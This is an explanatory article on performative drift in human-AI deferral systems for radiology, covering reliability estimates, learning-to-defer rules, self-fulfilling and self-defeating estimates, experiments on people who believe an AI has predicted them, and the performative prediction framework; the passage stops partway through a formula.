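# Performative Drift: How Human Reliability Changes When AI Systems Model and Assist People

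## What it means for an AI to estimate human reliability

Some AI systems act on an estimate of how often a person is right. For example, a hospital can use a system that reads some scans itself and passes the rest to a radiologist. This works well only if the system can estimate fairly accurately how the radiologist would do on each kind of scan. Once the system is in use, the radiologist's accuracy may change, because the work has changed or because the machine is easy to rely on, and the estimate is then out of date. Researchers who study prediction call this performative drift, meaning that deploying a model changes the thing it predicts.

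### A system that shares scans with a radiologist

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., 2022) describes CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind that works with an existing diagnostic AI. The diagnostic AI gives each image a score between 0 (certainly no disease) and 1 (certainly disease). A second, much simpler model accepts the AI's answer when the score is very low or very high, and defers to a clinician when the score is in between. Clinicians read the deferred images in the usual way, without any AI output.

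*Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) explains that a hospital needs three things for each past case to train the second model: the AI's score, the clinician's reading and the true outcome, for instance from a biopsy. The model can then compare how often the AI and the clinicians were right at each score. The clinicians' rate is a reliability estimate, meaning the value of human reliability that an AI system, or the people running it, act on.

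The AI's own confidence is not enough to decide whether it should defer to a radiologist. A model that is 70% sure of its answer should keep the case if the radiologist would be right 60% of the time, but hand it over if the radiologist would be right 95% of the time. CoDoC's benefit depended on how well the radiologists read compared with the AI. On archived UK mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the standard procedure of two readers plus arbitration, found as many cancers and cut the reading workload by about two thirds. On chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, it improved three of five commercial AI products. The two strongest products read so much better than the radiologists that deferring to a human gained nothing.

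Some systems include no explicit estimate of the person's reliability. In a Dutch study described in *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (Radiological Society of North America, 2025), the AI decided alone on the 38% of mammograms where it was certain, and two radiologists read the rest. The researchers set the thresholds on archived exams and compared the results with those of pairs of radiologists, so the design still includes an assumption about the radiologists.

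### Reliability on which cases, and under which conditions

Human reliability is the probability that a person's judgment is correct on a stated kind of case under stated conditions. An estimate that omits either the kind of case or the conditions can be badly misleading.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's ordinary workload, spread over nine months so that cancers stayed at about 1% of all scans. The service's 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in one laboratory session, where half the scans showed cancer, and missed 12%. The session differed from clinical work in more than the frequency of cancer, so frequency may not explain the whole gap. But misses also rose as targets became rarer in a laboratory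 experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, from 7% when targets appeared in 50% of displays to 16% when they appeared in 10% and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

A person's reliability also depends on the kind of case. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings from Norway's screening programme. They estimated that a radiologist flags 88.6% of the cancers that screening detects when the scan is tenth in an unbroken batch, but 82.4% when it is three-hundredth. Between the same two positions, the share of healthy scans that the radiologist correctly passes as normal rises from 94.8% to 96.8%. Because cancers are so rare, the study's rates imply that overall accuracy rises too, from about 94.8% to 96.7%. A system that tracked only overall accuracy would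 therefore rate the radiologist as improving, even though the radiologist was missing more cancers.

### Unaided accuracy, aided accuracy and catch rate

Another condition is whether the person sees an AI output before judging. Unaided accuracy is how often the person is right without seeing one, and aided accuracy is how often they are right after seeing one. The catch rate is the probability that the person rejects a wrong AI output. The table gives invented but plausible figures for one radiologist who answers a yes-or-no question on 1,000 scans, 150 of which the AI gets wrong.

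| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy | Right on 900 of 1,000 scans, no AI output shown | 90% |
| Aided accuracy | Right on 885 of 1,000 scans, AI output shown | 88.5% |
| Catch rate | Rejects 45 of the 150 wrong outputs | 30% |

The radiologist is good at reading scans and poor at catching the machine's mistakes. The aided figure hides this, because it mixes two quantities. If the AI is right with probability *q*, the person accepts right outputs with probability *s*, and the catch rate is *c*, then on a yes-or-no question

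$$\text{aided accuracy} = q\,s + (1-q)\,c$$

In this example, aided accuracy counts the 840 correct AI answers the radiologist accepted and the 45 AI errors the radiologist caught. If a better AI were right 98% of the time and the radiologist's habits stayed the same, aided accuracy would rise to 97.4%. It would still be 96.8% if the radiologist caught no errors. High aided accuracy is therefore very weak evidence that the person is catching the AI's errors.

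Whether a system should estimate clinicians' aided or unaided accuracy depends on its design. CoDoC's clinicians read deferred images without AI output, so the relevant measure is their unaided accuracy. In a Spanish trial with 31,301 women, the AI alone cleared the low-risk scans, and two radiologists read each of the others with AI support, according to the abstract in cancer.fr's *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026). An estimate for those radiologists has to be of their accuracy with AI support, which cannot be calculated from records made before the AI was introduced.

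Designers often use records of past human decisions to set a human baseline, a measured level of human performance that serves as a fixed reference for later decisions. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) took their baseline from decisions that German radiologists had made in routine screening without AI. At two sites whose data was not used in training, the average radiologist flagged 87.2% of the cancers that screening had detected and correctly passed 93.4% of the normal exams. The researchers then simulated a system that decides the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to a radiologist, using the archived human decision for each referred scan. The combination flagged 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers than the average radiologist and correctly passed 1.0 percentage point more of the normal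 exams.

Those gains depend on radiologists reading the referred scans the same way when they receive only those scans as when they read everything. Leibig and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation leaves out human-AI interaction. It also has the radiologist accept every confident AI suggestion, so the catch rate is zero. They argue that real oversight could only improve on this where the AI is wrong and the human corrects it. That is true, but a radiologist can also overrule an AI that was right.

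A baseline can measure speed instead of accuracy. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) models how much waiting time an AI saves when it moves urgent scans up the queue. It uses only reading speeds from before the AI was introduced, because the AI's effect on reading speed was unknown.

### The standard deferral rule

Training a system to decide, case by case, whether to answer itself or hand the case to a person goes by the name of learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved which rule makes the fewest errors. Write *x* for what the system can see of the case, *y* for the correct answer and *m* for the person's answer. If the system gives answer *k*, it errs with probability 1 − P(*y* = *k* | *x*), so its best answer is the most probable one. If it hands over, the error probability is 1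 − P(*m* = *y* | *x*). Taking the smaller of the two gives the rule: defer when

$$P(m = y \mid x) \;\ge\; \max_{k} P(y = k \mid x)$$

Under this rule, the model hands a case to the person when the person's probability of being correct is at least the model's probability for its own best answer. How ties are resolved does not affect the error count. Mozannar and Sontag give ties to the person, while *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), which covers several experts at once, gives them to the model.

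The rule builds on Chow's work on when a classifier should decline to answer. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) points out that the fixed penalty for declining in Chow's work represents an expert of known accuracy. The newer rule lets the person's accuracy vary from case to case but, in its standard form, not over time.

It also treats all errors as equally bad and ignores the person's time. Neither assumption holds in a clinic, but both are easy to change. If each consultation carries a penalty, the person has to outperform the model by at least that penalty to be consulted. CoDoC includes a weight that sets how much missed disease counts relative to false alarms.

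The deferral rule uses the person's true probability of being correct, but a running system has only an estimate. Suppose the model is right 85% of the time on a certain kind of scan, and the radiologist was right 90% of the time in tests before deployment. The system therefore defers to the radiologist, and its operators expect 1,000 errors on 10,000 such scans, where the model alone would have made 1,500. If the radiologist is now right only 80% of the time, there will be 2,000 errors, which is twice the expected number and 500 more than the model would have made alone.

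If the radiologist's accuracy had fallen only to 86%, they would have made 1,400 errors, so the forecast would have been wrong but deferring would still have been justified. Deferring becomes the wrong decision only when the radiologist's accuracy falls below the model's 85%. The system cannot detect this, because neither number it compares has changed. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, observe that most deferral systems assume a fixed expert, although their own method and that of *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) track a changing one.

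Reliability estimates are also used outside medicine. Mozannar and Sontag mention content moderation, where an algorithm removes the obvious violations and human moderators screen the rest. A company that pools labels from many annotators can give more weight to those with better records and audit reviewers with good records less often. Operators who let an AI system act once a person approves are relying on the rate at which that person catches errors, whether or not anyone has measured it.

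In the table's radiologist example, an AI output has a 15% chance of being wrong before review and still has about an 11% chance after the radiologist approves it, because 105 of the 945 approved outputs are errors. Someone who assumed that the radiologist would catch 90% of the AI's errors, based on an unaided accuracy of 90%, would have expected less than 2%.

### Intrinsic and performative drift

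*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) divides changes in a data stream into performative drift, caused by the deployed model, and intrinsic drift, caused by anything else. Applied to a person, intrinsic drift is the change in reliability that would have happened whichever model was in use.

Tiredness is the usual example of intrinsic drift. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops, in which the share of healthy scans correctly passed as normal fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. A fall of that size would change the deferral decision in the worked example. In the Norwegian data, however, the same measure rose as a batch went on. The review *Fatigue in radiology* reports that major discrepancies in trainees' readings rose from 1% to 2% in the last two hours of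 long shifts, but *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* found no significant effect of the time of day. Because these findings differ, intrinsic drift has to be measured in the setting where the system will run.

Mammography also provides a precedent for performative drift. Well before today's AI, radiologists began using computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on the image. *Artificial intelligence for abnormality detection in high volume neuroimaging* (2024), a review, cites one study in which this software lowered radiologists' sensitivity and another in which it lowered their overall accuracy. One possible reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. According to the review, nobody knows whether AI triage, which only reorders the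 queue, changes radiologists' long-term performance.

A system can also change how people perform without showing them anything, by changing which cases reach them. In the Spanish trial, radiologists in the AI arm read only about a third of the exams (Allegretto, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*). If the cleared scans contained almost no cancers, cancer became nearly three times as common among the scans left to read. Judging by the experiment of Evans and colleagues, this should make radiologists miss fewer cancers and raise more false alarms. The AI arm found 15% more cancers and recalled about 15% more women, but its radiologists also had AI support, so the trial cannot show how much the changed mix contributed. The system that Leibig and colleagues simulated would have little effect of this kind. It removes the scans it confidently classifies as cancer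 as well as those it confidently classifies as normal, so cancer stays about as common in the referred scans as in the whole population.

The two kinds of drift can occur together. Suppose the radiologist from the worked example, whose accuracy fell from 90% to 80%, would have fallen to 87% anyway because the hospital lengthened its shifts. Three points of the fall are then intrinsic and seven are performative, but a record of the radiologist's accuracy over time shows only the total of ten. Ordinary drift detectors have the same limit, according to Gower-Winter and colleagues, because they can detect that the data have changed without identifying the cause. The cause affects whether measuring again is enough. If longer shifts explain the whole fall, the system can use the new measurement for as long as the shifts stay the same. If the system caused the fall, acting on the new measurement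 changes which scans the radiologist sees, and the radiologist's reliability may change again.

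## Stale, self-fulfilling and self-defeating estimates

If a hospital keeps measuring its radiologist's accuracy and updating its estimate, the figures may never settle, or they may settle at a poor value. The outcome depends on how the radiologist responds to the estimate that the system acts on.

### How an estimate reaches the person

A reliability estimate affects a person only through what people or systems do with it. It can change the advice the person sees, the cases they are given, and what they know about how they are rated. A system with a low estimate of a radiologist might display its own answer on more scans, and the radiologist might then check those scans less carefully. The estimate also influences how many and what kind of scans the radiologist is given, and so how tired and practised they are. A reviewer who learns that a system rates them as unreliable may try harder or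 lose confidence, even if their assigned work stays the same.

CoDoC shows clinicians no AI output, so it can affect them only through allocation and knowledge. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023) separated these two routes in an experiment in which 196 people sorted distorted images into 16 categories. A model trained on other people's answers estimated which images a person would get right, and passed images to participants by the standard deferral rule.

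Participants who knew that an AI had chosen their images got 84.5% right. Those who did not know got 83.7% right on images chosen the same way, which is not a significant difference. Another group got 67.1% right on randomly chosen images, so having the AI choose the images raised accuracy by about 17 percentage points.

Most of that difference may have arisen because the model picked images that people tend to get right, so the same person would have scored higher on them even without changing. Hemmer and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to greater confidence, but they measured confidence after the task, when people given easier images had good reason to feel confident. Comparing the groups on the same images would have shown whether allocation changed how well people performed. The task also took only about ten minutes, which is too short for much practice or tiredness.

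There is better evidence that believing an AI is judging them can change how people behave. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found that people present themselves as more analytical when an AI assesses them, because they believe that AI values analytical traits. The research comprised twelve studies with over 13,000 participants (University of St.Gallen, *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*, 2025). But it concerns how candidates present themselves, and a radiologist who wants to look analytical will not necessarily read scans any better or worse.

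### Can a forecast come true after people act on it?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts his reasoning that any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome and made the forecast wrong. Forecasts of natural events such as eclipses do not have this problem, because publishing them does not affect when the events happen.

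Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), which dealt with prices. They distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public predictions, which can, and asked whether a public prediction could change events and still be correct. Herbert Simon made the same argument about election forecasts, also in 1954.

For human reliability, the equivalent of a public prediction is an estimate that a system acts on, even if the radiologist never sees it. Write *e* for the estimate and *p* for the reliability that the person ends up with once the system has acted on it. Then

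$$p = R(e)$$

where *R* is the response function, the rule that gives the resulting reliability for each possible estimate. An estimate comes true if *R*(*e*) = *e*. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that at least one such estimate exists whenever *R* is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps.

For a single estimate, the proof can be drawn on a graph with the estimate *e* on the horizontal axis and the resulting reliability *R*(*e*) on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. Estimates that come true lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. The curve must start on or above the diagonal, because reliability cannot be below 0, and end on or below it, because reliability cannot be above 1. An unbroken curve must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere, so at least one estimate comes true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same conclusion for several estimates at once,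 such as one for each kind of scan.

A radiologist might get slightly more tired as the system relies on them more, so that *R*(*e*) = 0.95 − 0.10*e*. If the system acts on an estimate of 0.90, the radiologist's reliability becomes 0.86 and the estimate is wrong. If it acts on an estimate of about 0.864, their reliability becomes 0.864 and the estimate is correct. Acting on a forecast can therefore make it wrong, as Morgenstern argued, but does not always do so.

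A forecaster can know that such an estimate exists without knowing its value. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that forecasters would have to know *R* itself, including how far people will believe the forecast. A hospital, for example, would need to know how its radiologist performs under workloads that nobody has tried. Jordan (1980) narrowed the original result in *On the predictability of economic events*, which studied markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless forecasters base it on a very narrow class of data.

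A stale estimate was right when it was measured but is wrong now because the person has changed, for whatever reason. A self-defeating estimate becomes wrong because the system acted on it, so the value of the response function, *R*(*e*), differs from *e*. If a correct estimate of a radiologist's reliability becomes wrong because the system relies heavily on the radiologist, it is both self-defeating and stale, but if it becomes wrong because of longer shifts, it is only stale. A self-fulfilling estimate comes true because the system acted on it, and a different estimate would have led to a different result.

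### Two examples with a deferral threshold

The system in the earlier example is right 85% of the time on a certain kind of scan. It hands these scans to the radiologist only if it estimates the radiologist's accuracy on them to be at least 85%. The table shows two invented radiologists, one who needs practice to stay accurate and one who tires under a heavy load.

| Radiologist | Estimate acted on | Who decides the scans | Resulting reliability | Errors per 10,000 scans |
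|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs practice | 0.90 | Radiologist | 0.90 | 1,000 |
| Needs practice | 0.75 | System | 0.75 | 1,500 |
| Tires easily | 0.90 | Radiologist | 0.80 | 2,000 |
| Tires easily | 0.80 | System | 0.90 | 1,500 |

The radiologist who needs practice stays at 0.90 while reading these scans and falls to 0.75 without them. The size of the fall is invented, and how quickly real skills fade without practice is an empirical question. In this example, estimates of 0.90 and 0.75 are both self-fulfilling, and chance in the first test may determine which one the hospital ends up with. If it tests a radiologist whose true accuracy is 0.90 on 50 scans, there is about a 12% chance that the score will fall below 0.85. The system then stops handing over scans, the radiologist loses practice, and the next test gives a score near 0.75. The low first score then looks correct, or even too high.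 Testing on 200 scans would cut the chance of a first score below 0.85 to about 1%.

At 0.75, the system follows the standard deferral rule correctly, because it is more accurate than the radiologist. But it makes 500 more errors per 10,000 scans than the hospital would have had if the radiologist had stayed in practice. The rule compares only their current accuracy and leaves out how the deferral decision will change the radiologist's accuracy.

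No estimate comes true for the radiologist who tires easily. Any estimate of at least 0.85 leads to a heavy load and a reliability of 0.80, while any lower estimate leads to a light load and a reliability of 0.90. A hospital that regularly measures reliability and updates its estimate will alternate between the two. Each measurement is accurate when the hospital takes it but wrong soon after the system acts on it. The system also ends up deferring when the radiologist is tired and keeping the scans when the radiologist is fresh. If the two phases last equally long, the hospital averages 1,750 errors per 10,000 scans, which is worse than if the system never deferred.

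Both response functions jump at 0.85, so the 1954 result, which requires continuity, does not apply to either. Continuity is sufficient for some estimate to come true but not necessary, as the radiologist who needs practice shows. The graph of *R* starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it can avoid the diagonal only by jumping downwards across it. The tired radiologist's graph does this, falling from 0.90 to 0.80 at the threshold. The jumps come from the system's all-or-nothing rule, and a person's tiredness or skill may still respond smoothly to the amount of work.

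A gradual rule would therefore restore continuity. Suppose the system hands over no scans at an estimate of 0.80, all of them at 0.90, and a proportionate share in between. Suppose too that the radiologist's accuracy falls from 0.90 by one percentage point for every tenth of the scans they read. An estimate of 0.85 now comes true, because the radiologist reads half the scans and ends up at 0.85. But a hospital that starts with an estimate of 0.90 and replaces it with each new measurement still swings between 0.90 and 0.80. It would reach 0.85 if it averaged the old estimate with the new measurement.

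Even at 0.85, the radiologist is only as accurate as the system, so the hospital gains nothing and the total is still 1,500 errors. Always handing the radiologist a quarter of the scans would keep their accuracy at 0.875 and give about 1,440 errors, so an estimate that comes true doesn't necessarily lead to the fewest errors.

The system can also get round the jump by randomising its estimates. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proved that a system can learn predictions that match outcomes on average, however abruptly outcomes respond to them. Suppose the tired radiologist's accuracy depends only on the same day's workload, and the system picks at random each day between an estimate of 0.85 and one just below it. The radiologist is right 80% of the time on heavy days and 90% on light days, so accuracy averages 85% over days, as predicted. But the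 estimate is off by about five points every day, and the system still relies on the radiologist only on the days when they are tired. Perdomo also shows more generally that predictions can match outcomes closely and still be as poor as any available, because a different prediction would have led to outcomes that were easier to predict.

The problem of the radiologist who needs practice remains even when the deferral rule is smooth. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a learner who chooses how many tasks to give to an AI, with no threshold. The learner's skill grows with practice and decays with delegation, and the learner delegates more whenever the AI does better than they do. When the share of delegated tasks is fixed, skill settles at the same level wherever it starts, but if the share responds to performance, the learner ends up either highly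 skilled and delegating nothing or unskilled and delegating everything. Two learners who start out almost alike can end up at opposite extremes, and a more capable AI widens the range of starting points that lead to the unskilled outcome. Huang and Vishnoi intended the model to show what kinds of outcome are possible, and did not fit it to data on real learners.

### Why measuring again may not help

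If the hospital acts on an estimate of 0.75 and then measures 0.75, the estimate may be self-fulfilling or simply accurate. It is self-fulfilling if a different estimate would also have been confirmed had the system acted on that one, because then the radiologist's reliability depends on which estimate the system uses. This is true of the radiologist who needs practice, who would have measured 0.90 if the system had acted on an estimate of 0.90. A different radiologist might read this kind of scan at 0.75 however many they saw. For that person 0.75 is simply accurate, and an estimate of 0.90 would soon prove wrong.

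An estimate can be self-fulfilling even if no other estimate would have come true, though this is a milder case. For the radiologist with *R*(*e*) = 0.95 − 0.10*e*, only an estimate of 0.864 comes true. Acting on it still influenced the radiologist's reliability, since an estimate of 0.90 would have led to 0.86 instead. The estimate is therefore self-fulfilling under the definition used here, but the hospital has no other self-confirming estimate to move to. Some writers use the term more loosely. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, for instance, counts any prediction as self-fulfilling if it matches the predictor's beliefs about the world once the prediction has been made. By that definition, even an accurate estimate of someone who never responds to the system would be self-fulfilling.

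Retesting exposes a stale estimate. If the system is using 0.90 and the radiologist now scores 0.80 on a large enough test, the estimate is out of date. A self-fulfilling estimate passes the same check every time, because the system has already shaped the person being tested. More test scans would only make the hospital more confident in 0.75. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) makes the general point that testing someone without the AI shows what they can do now, after their history of using it, but not what they could have done with a different history. To find that out, the hospital would have to act on a different estimate, for example by giving some radiologists these scans for a few months despite their low scores.

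Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a similar property of whole models, called performative stability. A model is performatively stable if the data collected after its deployment give no reason to replace it. They compare this to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

A model's measured accuracy can improve even while its use harms people. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for people in the last stages of cancer. To spare some patients the side effects, a hospital uses a model to predict who will survive for six months, and treats only those with the best prospects. The model predicts poor survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but those tumours respond best to radiotherapy. Without it, these patients die sooner,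 as predicted. Their survival falls further behind that of patients with slower-growing tumours, so the model becomes better at telling the two groups apart.

Estimates of reliability could be self-fulfilling. Suppose a hospital rates one radiologist at 0.90 and another at 0.84, and sends all the difficult scans to the first. If the second radiologist's reliability then falls to 0.75 from lack of practice, the ranking will look even more justified than it did at the start.

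van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that good systems can look bad. If a hospital begins to treat high-risk patients whom it previously left untreated, and the treatment works, many of the predicted bad outcomes will not occur, and the model will seem to have become worse. They conclude that accuracy after deployment does not on its own show whether a model has helped. For a reliability estimate, a failed prediction could likewise be good news. A low estimate might lead a hospital to offer a radiologist more training, and the radiologist might improve as a result.

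### Experiments on people who think an AI has predicted them

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports the most direct experiments on the knowledge route, in four online studies with 1,305 people. The studies concern choices with money at stake, so they don't measure participants' accuracy, but they show what can happen when people believe that an AI has already predicted what they will do.

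The set-up comes from Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in philosophy. Box A contains $1, and Box B contains either $3 or nothing. Participants can take both boxes or only Box B. The researchers tell them, falsely, that an AI has already predicted their choice. They say that Box B contains $3 if the AI predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and is empty if it predicted that the participant would take both. Participants do not see a prediction or learn how accurate the AI is supposed to be, and they know that their choice cannot change what is in Box B.

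Taking both boxes pays $1 more than taking only Box B, whatever Box B contains. But someone who treats their choice as evidence of what the AI predicted may reason differently. If the AI is right with probability *a*, people who take only Box B receive 3*a* dollars on average, and people who take both receive 1 + 3(1 − *a*). By this reasoning, taking only Box B is better if *a* is more than two thirds.

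In the first study, 41 of 100 people took only Box B when they thought that an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel determined the contents. In the second, with 601 people, the figures were 45.0% for an AI and 15.3% for a random generator. Among people who chatted with an AI system beforehand, the figure was similar, at 42.0%. Across both studies, the supposed AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the guaranteed dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). It reduced earnings by 10.7% if Box B was always full and by 42.9% if it was always empty, because the lost dollar is a smaller share of the $4 available when the box is full than of the $1 available when it is empty.

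The effect also occurs when a human expert makes the prediction. In the third study, 303 people considered hypothetical situations, such as whether to attend another job interview when an employer has already predicted whether they will. They gave up the guaranteed benefit in 26.7% of cases when an AI made the prediction, 36.6% when a human expert made it and 10.6% when there was no prediction.

Naito and Shirado explain these results by saying that an AI prediction leads people to treat their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. Some of the data fit this explanation poorly. In the second study, people in the AI groups thought on average that the AI would be right about 62% of the time, below the two thirds needed to make taking only Box B worthwhile. People who took one box also gave similar estimates to those who took both. Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differed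 in how closely they linked their final choice to what they had expected to choose, but they could not measure this for each person. Some participants also wrote that they had taken only Box B to do the opposite of what the AI predicted. They had probably misunderstood the payoffs, because Box B would have been empty if the AI had predicted that they would take both.

The fourth study bears on self-fulfilling predictions. Its 201 participants made the same choice five times and saw the prediction and the result after each round. The supposed AI always predicted that about half of them would take only Box B and that the rest would take both boxes. Although these predictions were arbitrary, their overall accuracy rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last. Naito and Shirado see this as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which an arbitrary prediction brings about what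 it predicts.

The overall figure combines two different results. When the AI always predicted that people would take both boxes, the share who took only Box B fell to 30.6% by the last round, so the prediction was right about 69% of the time in that round. When it always predicted that people would take only Box B, their behaviour did not change significantly, and the published figures imply that the prediction was right about 49% of the time in the last round. If both predictions had been self-fulfilling, both should have become more accurate.

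There is a simpler explanation for the group that did. People in that group found Box B empty in every round, so anyone who took only that box earned nothing. They could learn to take the guaranteed dollar as well without believing that the AI knew anything about them. In the other group, Box B was always full. People who took only that box received $3 each time, so they had less reason to try taking both, even though that would have paid $4. Learning from the payoffs would therefore produce much the same pattern the researchers found.

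People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy also moved in opposite directions in the two groups. Naito and Shirado report that the average belief stayed at about 57.6%, but their regression results imply that beliefs rose by about 1.0 percentage point per round in the group that always found Box B empty and fell by about 1.3 points per round in the other group. Both groups were adjusting towards the accuracy they had observed. The rise in the first group gives some support to the researchers' concern that people will credit an AI for success that came from their own adaptation.

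The predictions clearly influenced behaviour, since about 69% of people took both boxes in the last round after one prediction and about 51% after the other. But the prediction also determined how much money was in the box, so the study cannot separate the effects of being predicted and being paid. A third group, for whom a random device left Box B empty five times in a row, would have helped to separate them. The researchers decided against including one, arguing that a random device cannot convey a lasting expectation about a person without deception. They did compare the 30.6% who took only Box B in the last round, in the group where about 69% took both, with the 15.3% who took only Box B under the random generator in the second study, and found the first figure significantly higher. However, the people in the second study chose only once, so they did not have five rounds in which to learn.

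## What performative prediction says about retraining

A hospital that keeps testing its radiologist and updating its estimate is retraining a model on data that the model has helped to produce. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out what happens when this retraining is repeated. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later surveyed their framework.

### The framework, applied to a radiologist

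The results from 1954 concerned one forecast and one outcome. A working system gives a separate estimate for every scan, so the framework deals with whole models. Here *x* is the scan data available to the system, and *y* is the outcome, 1 if the radiologist reads the scan correctly and 0 if not. The model uses *x* to estimate the probability that *y* = 1, and θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

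The distribution map, *D*(θ), gives the data that result from deploying a model with parameters θ. Here, it describes which scans reach the radiologist and how often the radiologist reads each kind correctly once the hospital uses the model. It plays the same role as the response function *R*, but for a whole model instead of one number. The hospital does not know this map, so it can only deploy a model and observe the resulting data.

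A loss function, ℓ(*z*; θ), scores the model on one case *z* = (*x*, *y*). With squared loss, an estimate of 0.75 costs 0.0625 if the radiologist turns out to be right and 0.5625 if they turn out to be wrong. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all. A performatively stable model, θ<sub>PS</sub>, meets a different condition, which is that no other model would do better on the data that θ<sub>PS</sub> produces:

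$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

The test for stability compares models on the same fixed data, while the test for optimality scores each model on the data as changed by that model.

In repeated retraining, the hospital uses model θ<sub>t</sub> for a while, collects the radiologist's readings and the true diagnoses, and fits the next model to them:

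$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

If the current model is stable, retraining returns the same model.

### A biased coin

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues illustrate these ideas with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. The outcome of the flip can stand for whether the radiologist is right. Suppose half the scans show a familiar kind of disease (*x* = +1) and half an unfamiliar kind (*x* = −1). Before the hospital deploys anything, the radiologist is right on 70% of familiar scans and 30% of unfamiliar ones. The 30% may still be better than chance, because the radiologist chooses among several diagnoses.

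The model has a single parameter. It estimates the radiologist's reliability as 0.5 + θ on familiar scans and 0.5 − θ on unfamiliar ones. The hospital plans the radiologist's training around these estimates, so a larger θ brings more practice with familiar scans and less with unfamiliar ones. The radiologist's reliability becomes

$$P(y = 1 \mid x) = 0.5 + \mu x + \varepsilon\theta x$$

where μ = 0.2 is the difference that existed already and ε = 0.2 is the strength of the response. For every 10 points by which the estimate for familiar scans exceeds 50%, the radiologist gains 2 points on familiar scans and loses 2 on unfamiliar ones.

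Training on data from before deployment gives θ = 0.20. Once the hospital uses that model, reliability on familiar scans rises to 74%, so retraining gives θ = 0.24. Retraining again gives 0.248, and further rounds approach the stable value of 0.25, found by solving θ = μ + εθ to get θ = μ/(1 − ε). The performatively optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33.

| Model | θ | Estimate on familiar scans | Resulting reliability on familiar scans | Average loss |
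|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary solution | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Retrained once | 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% | 0.1886 |
| Retrained twice | 0.248 | 74.8% | 74.96% | 0.1877 |
| Performatively stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Performatively optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The stable model is calibrated, meaning that its estimates match how often the radiologist is right. The optimal model overstates reliability on familiar scans by nearly 7 points and understates it on unfamiliar scans by the same amount, yet its loss is lower. If the radiologist is right with probability *p* and the model estimates *q*, the average squared loss is

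$$p(1-p) + (p-q)^2$$

The first term measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and is largest when *p* is 0.5. The second measures the error in the estimate. For the stable model the two terms are 0.1875 and 0, and for the optimal model they are about 0.1789 and 0.0044. The optimal model's exaggerated estimates push the radiologist's reliability further from 50% on both kinds of scan. This makes outcomes easier to predict, which lowers the first term by more than the error in the estimates raises the second.

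Patients gain nothing from this, because the radiologist is right on 50% of all scans under every model in the table. Each gain on familiar scans comes with an equal loss on unfamiliar ones. "Optimal" here means only that the model predicts the radiologist with the least error.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term learning for fitting the data as they are now, and steering for changing the data into something easier to predict. If φ is the model in use and the hospital is considering θ, the performative risk of θ splits into two parts:

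$$PR(\theta) = \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\varphi)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\varphi))\big]$$

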